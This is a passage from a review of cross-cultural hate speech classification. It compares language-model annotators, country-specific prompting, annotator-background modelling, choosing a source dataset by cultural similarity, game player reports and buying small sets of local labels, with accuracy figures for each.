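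The study also tests the guard models outside their intended use, which is judging requests to chatbots. A founder, a co-founder and an adviser of a company that sells software for detecting harmful behaviour wrote the study, and they argue for the company's behavioural approach. They didn't test the company's product, and they published the results for every sentence, so others can check the figures.

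### Language models as annotators in Singapore

Singapore is a useful place to compare languages because people there discuss the same groups and events in English, Chinese and Malay. Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, collected 31 million posts and comments from Facebook, Reddit and YouTube in 2025 and used language models to find the hateful ones. To choose a model, he tested eight on 211 difficult items that humans had labelled. The best, Microsoft's Phi-4, had a kappa of 0.42 with the human labels, and the worst had 0.17.

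The models differed greatly in strictness. Dividing a model's recall by its precision gives the number of items it flags relative to the number humans flag. Google's Gemma 2 had a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.43, so it flagged nearly twice as many items as the humans did. Mistral Small had a recall of 0.25 and a precision of 0.70, so it flagged about a third as many. A researcher who used Gemma to count hate speech in these items would report more than five times as much as one who used Mistral. Ferrara concludes that absolute amounts of hate aren't well defined when language models do the labelling, and relies on comparisons between groups instead.

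The low agreement applies to borderline cases. In a random sample of 89 labels from the final pipeline, balanced across categories, Phi-4's kappa with human labels was 0.91. It was 1.00 in English, 0.89 in Chinese and 0.65 in Malay, though each language had at most a few dozen comments. The same model can therefore look accurate in general and poor on contested posts.

Phi-4 labelled English machine translations of the Chinese and Malay comments, and its labels had a kappa of only 0.56 with native-language judgements. This also weakens one of Ferrara's main findings, that people attack different groups in the three languages but justify the attacks in similar ways. Labelling everything in English with a single model might make the justifications look more alike than they are.

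### Naming the country in the prompt

The simplest way to adapt a language model to an audience is to name the audience's country in the prompt. The CREHate researchers asked GPT-4 whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", "in Australia" and so on, and compared its answers with that country's labels. Naming the country left accuracy unchanged for Britain and lowered it slightly for the others, by 1.4 points for Singapore.

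The country's name changed 6.5–8% of GPT-4's answers. Each change either corrected a mistake or created one, since there were only two possible answers. If 7% of the answers for Singapore changed and accuracy fell by 1.4 points, about 2.8% became right and 4.2% became wrong. The word "Singapore" evidently changed GPT-4's answers without bringing them closer to what Singaporeans find hateful.

Prompting is meant to correct label drift without local labels, but it didn't do so here. The result is from 2023, and a newer model may know more about Singapore. Cai and Zafarani found something similar with Llama 2, an older and weaker model. Given only a post, it correctly predicted an individual annotator's label 57.2% of the time. Adding the annotator's background changed this to 56.8%, while adding five posts the annotator had already labelled raised it to 61.5%, which is still a poor score.

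### Modelling the annotator's background

Cai and Zafarani tried to learn the link between annotators' backgrounds and their judgements from the labels. CREHate records eight traits for each annotator, including nationality, religion, gender and politics. Few annotators share all eight, so there is too little data to leara separate standard for each profile. Their method breaks each profile into smaller combinations of traits that more people share.

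It works as follows:

1. List every combination of an annotator's traits. A male American Christian belongs to "male", "American", "male American", "American Christian" and so on. Eight traits give 255 combinations per person, and more than 60,000 across the 1,064 annotators.
2. For each combination and post, pool the labels of everyone who has those traits and labelled that post. These pooled labels, weighted to emphasise what is distinctive about a combination, fill a large table with a row for each combination and a column for each post.
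3. Compress the table. The method gives each combination l a list of 128 numbers, p_l, and each post j another, q_j, and chooses them so that the formula Ŷ_lj = μ + b_l + b_j + q_j·p_l comes close to the table's entries. Here μ is the overall average, b_l is the combination's general tendency, b_j is the post's, and the product q_j·p_l captures how that combination reacts to that kind of post.
4. Represent a person as a weighted sum of the lists for all their combinations. The training process learns the weights. This sum is the person's "hate subspace".
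5. Give a classifier the person's list, the post's list and a numerical summary of the text. It returns the probability that this person would call this post hateful.

The method predicted individual labels with 77.4% accuracy, against 76.4% for the best of six conventional models that also received the annotators' traits. When Cai and Zafarani removed the hate subspace from the method, accuracy fell to 76.2%. The gain in their data is therefore real but small. It shrinks further for a new post, which has no labels from which to build the list q_j. Without q_j, accuracy was 76.8%.

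A model can also score 77% with little information about the annotator. Under the same beta-distribution assumption as before, a model that ignored who the annotator was and always gave the majority label would match about 78% of individual labels in CREHate.

Cai and Zafarani doubt that their model captures culture. They gave it the phrase "These disgusting" followed by a group, expecting it to predict that women would react more strongly to an insult to women, and men to an insult to men. It predicted a stronger reaction from women in both cases, with scores of 0.63 for women and 0.60 for men on the insult to men. Women might be more sensitive to such language, but the predictions showed no sign of a link between a person's identity and the target of the insult.

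This method addresses only drift, since all the posts are in English. It needs a lot of data. The training set was 70% of CREHate, or roughly 27,000 individual labels, and a developer would need labels from people with similar traits before making predictions for a new country.

### Choosing a source by cultural similarity

Developers without local labels could import them from a country with similar norms. In *Cultural Compass*, Zhou, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) tested whether surveys of national values can identify such a country. They used nine offensive-language datasets in eight languages, all with annotators of known nationality. They trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on the other eight, which gave 72 source-target pairs and a measured ranking of sources for every target.

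They then trained a separate model to predict the rankings. Its cultural features came from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's survey scores for countries on traits such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Each feature was the source country's score divided by the target country's. They judged the predictions mainly by mean average precision, which is 100 when the three best sources are at the top of the predicted list.

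| Features used to predict the best sources | Offensive language | Grammatical parsing |
|---|---|---|
| National values | 53.7 | 34.5 |
| Language use and data features, such as vocabulary overlap | 53.8 | 54.4 |
| Grammatical similarity | 40.0 | 58.1 |
| Geographical distance | 30.6 | 34.1 |

National values were about as good as the best other features for offensive language, but much less useful for parsing (working out a sentence's grammar). This fits the idea that shared values make offensive-language labels easier to transfer. Adding the values to existing sets of language features also improved predictions, in one case from 57.8 to 73.3.

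However, there were only nine targets, and the score for national values ranged from 31 for the Hindi and Korean datasets to 100 for the Polish one. The American and British datasets, the clearest cultural match, were each other's best source, but the same team built both with the same categories, so the annotation scheme may matter as much as shared values.

Choosing a better source can reduce both language error and drift, but it doesn't fully correct either, because the classifier still learns another country's judgements. The method can rank sources without local labels, but in their experiments Zhou and colleagues used labelled posts from the target dataset to decide when to stop training, so the transfers still relied on some local labels.

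### Player reports in an online game

An early study found a way to bring local opinion into a running system. Riot Games, the developer of the online team game *League of Legends*, ran a "Tribunal" where players voted on whether to punish others whom teammates or opponents had repeatedly reported. Blackburn and Kwak (2014), in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, collected 1.46 million cases from North America, Western Europe and South Korea and trained a classifier to predict the verdicts.

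The classifier reached an AUC of about 0.80 using the chat logs, the players' performance and the reports together, and about 0.72 using any one of them. Training on cases where the vote was overwhelming worked better than training on close ones, even for predicting close votes. Blackburn and Kwak also report that the classifier worked well when they moved it between regions.

Their main measure was AUC, so the results are better evidence about ranking than about regional thresholds. The strong features included how many teammates had reported a player and how many had added a comment. Because those reports come from people in the region, they give the classifier some information about local norms without new training labels. A social media platform could use reports from its users in the same way, but *League of Legends* had the advantage that every reporter had been in the match.

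Player reports can correct some drift and avoid some language error, since a report count is the same in any language. But groups can abuse them by reporting someone they dislike, and a system that gives reports much weight would then reflect the judgements of whoever reports most.

### Buying a limited number of local labels

Collecting new labels is the most direct remedy, but developers need to know how many to collect. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan published the most detailed estimates in *Self-Train, Then Buy* (November 2026). They moved a small BERT classifier between three English hate speech datasets, which gave six transfers. The datasets differ in definitions, sources and annotators, so each transfer changed the labelling habits as well as the posts.

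Without adaptation, the average AUC was 0.67. Llama 3, a much larger model, reached 0.87 with prompting alone. The researchers then had Llama label the new dataset and trained BERT on Llama's most confident labels. BERT reached 0.86 without any human labels from the new dataset, and it costs much less to run than Llama.

Next they added human labels in batches of 200. The table shows the average AUC when they chose the posts at random.

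| Training data from the new dataset | 200 human labels | 1,000 human labels | 2,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Llama's labels and human labels | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

With the best way of choosing posts for each transfer, the combination needed 200 to 800 human labels to beat every method that used none. With 2,000 labels it averaged 0.91, though this figure is a little optimistic because the researchers picked the best version after seeing the test results.

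Human labels helped largely by replacing Llama's wrong ones. Of the labels Llama gave with at least 85% confidence, 7% were wrong in one dataset, 24% in another and 35% in HateXplain. In HateXplain, 99% of the mistakes were posts that Llama labelled hateful and the dataset did not, so Llama was much stricter. This is partly because Shubeli and colleagues simplified the data by counting posts without a majority label as not hateful.

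More labels didn't always help. In the official test set of HatEval, one of the datasets, tweets containing certain words are hateful at a different rate than in the training data. On this test set, BERT stayed below Llama even with 2,000 human labels, scoring 0.66 and 0.68 against 0.76. Labels from the right country may help just as little if they come from the wrong platform or year.

Of these methods, this one has the best chance of correcting drift because the new labels contain the local judgement. They also teach the classifier local vocabulary, so a developer can't tell from the higher score whether its judgement or its vocabulary improved. But the experiment changed neither the language nor the country, so 200 to 800 labels is only a starting point for a move from English to Thai. In earlier tests by Röttger and colleagues, most of the gain for Italian came within the first 200 local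 posts, which suggests a similar number.

A majority label from five annotators takes five judgements, so 800 labels require 4,000 judgements, and contested posts need larger panels. Random sampling is inefficient on a real platform. Tonneau and colleagues found that about 0.29% of tweets are hateful, and at that rate a random sample of 200 would contain fewer than one hateful tweet on average.

Developers therefore usually choose which posts to label. For the two transfers into HateXplain, the classifier outperformed the best label-free method after 800 human labels when Shubeli and colleagues chose the posts on which Llama was least certain. With random selection, it needed 1,200 labels for one transfer and 1,600 for the other. But choosing uncertain posts misses those that the model confidently considers harmless and local readers find offensive. To find them, a developer has to label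 some posts that the model considers easy, or ask local people which ones it has missed.
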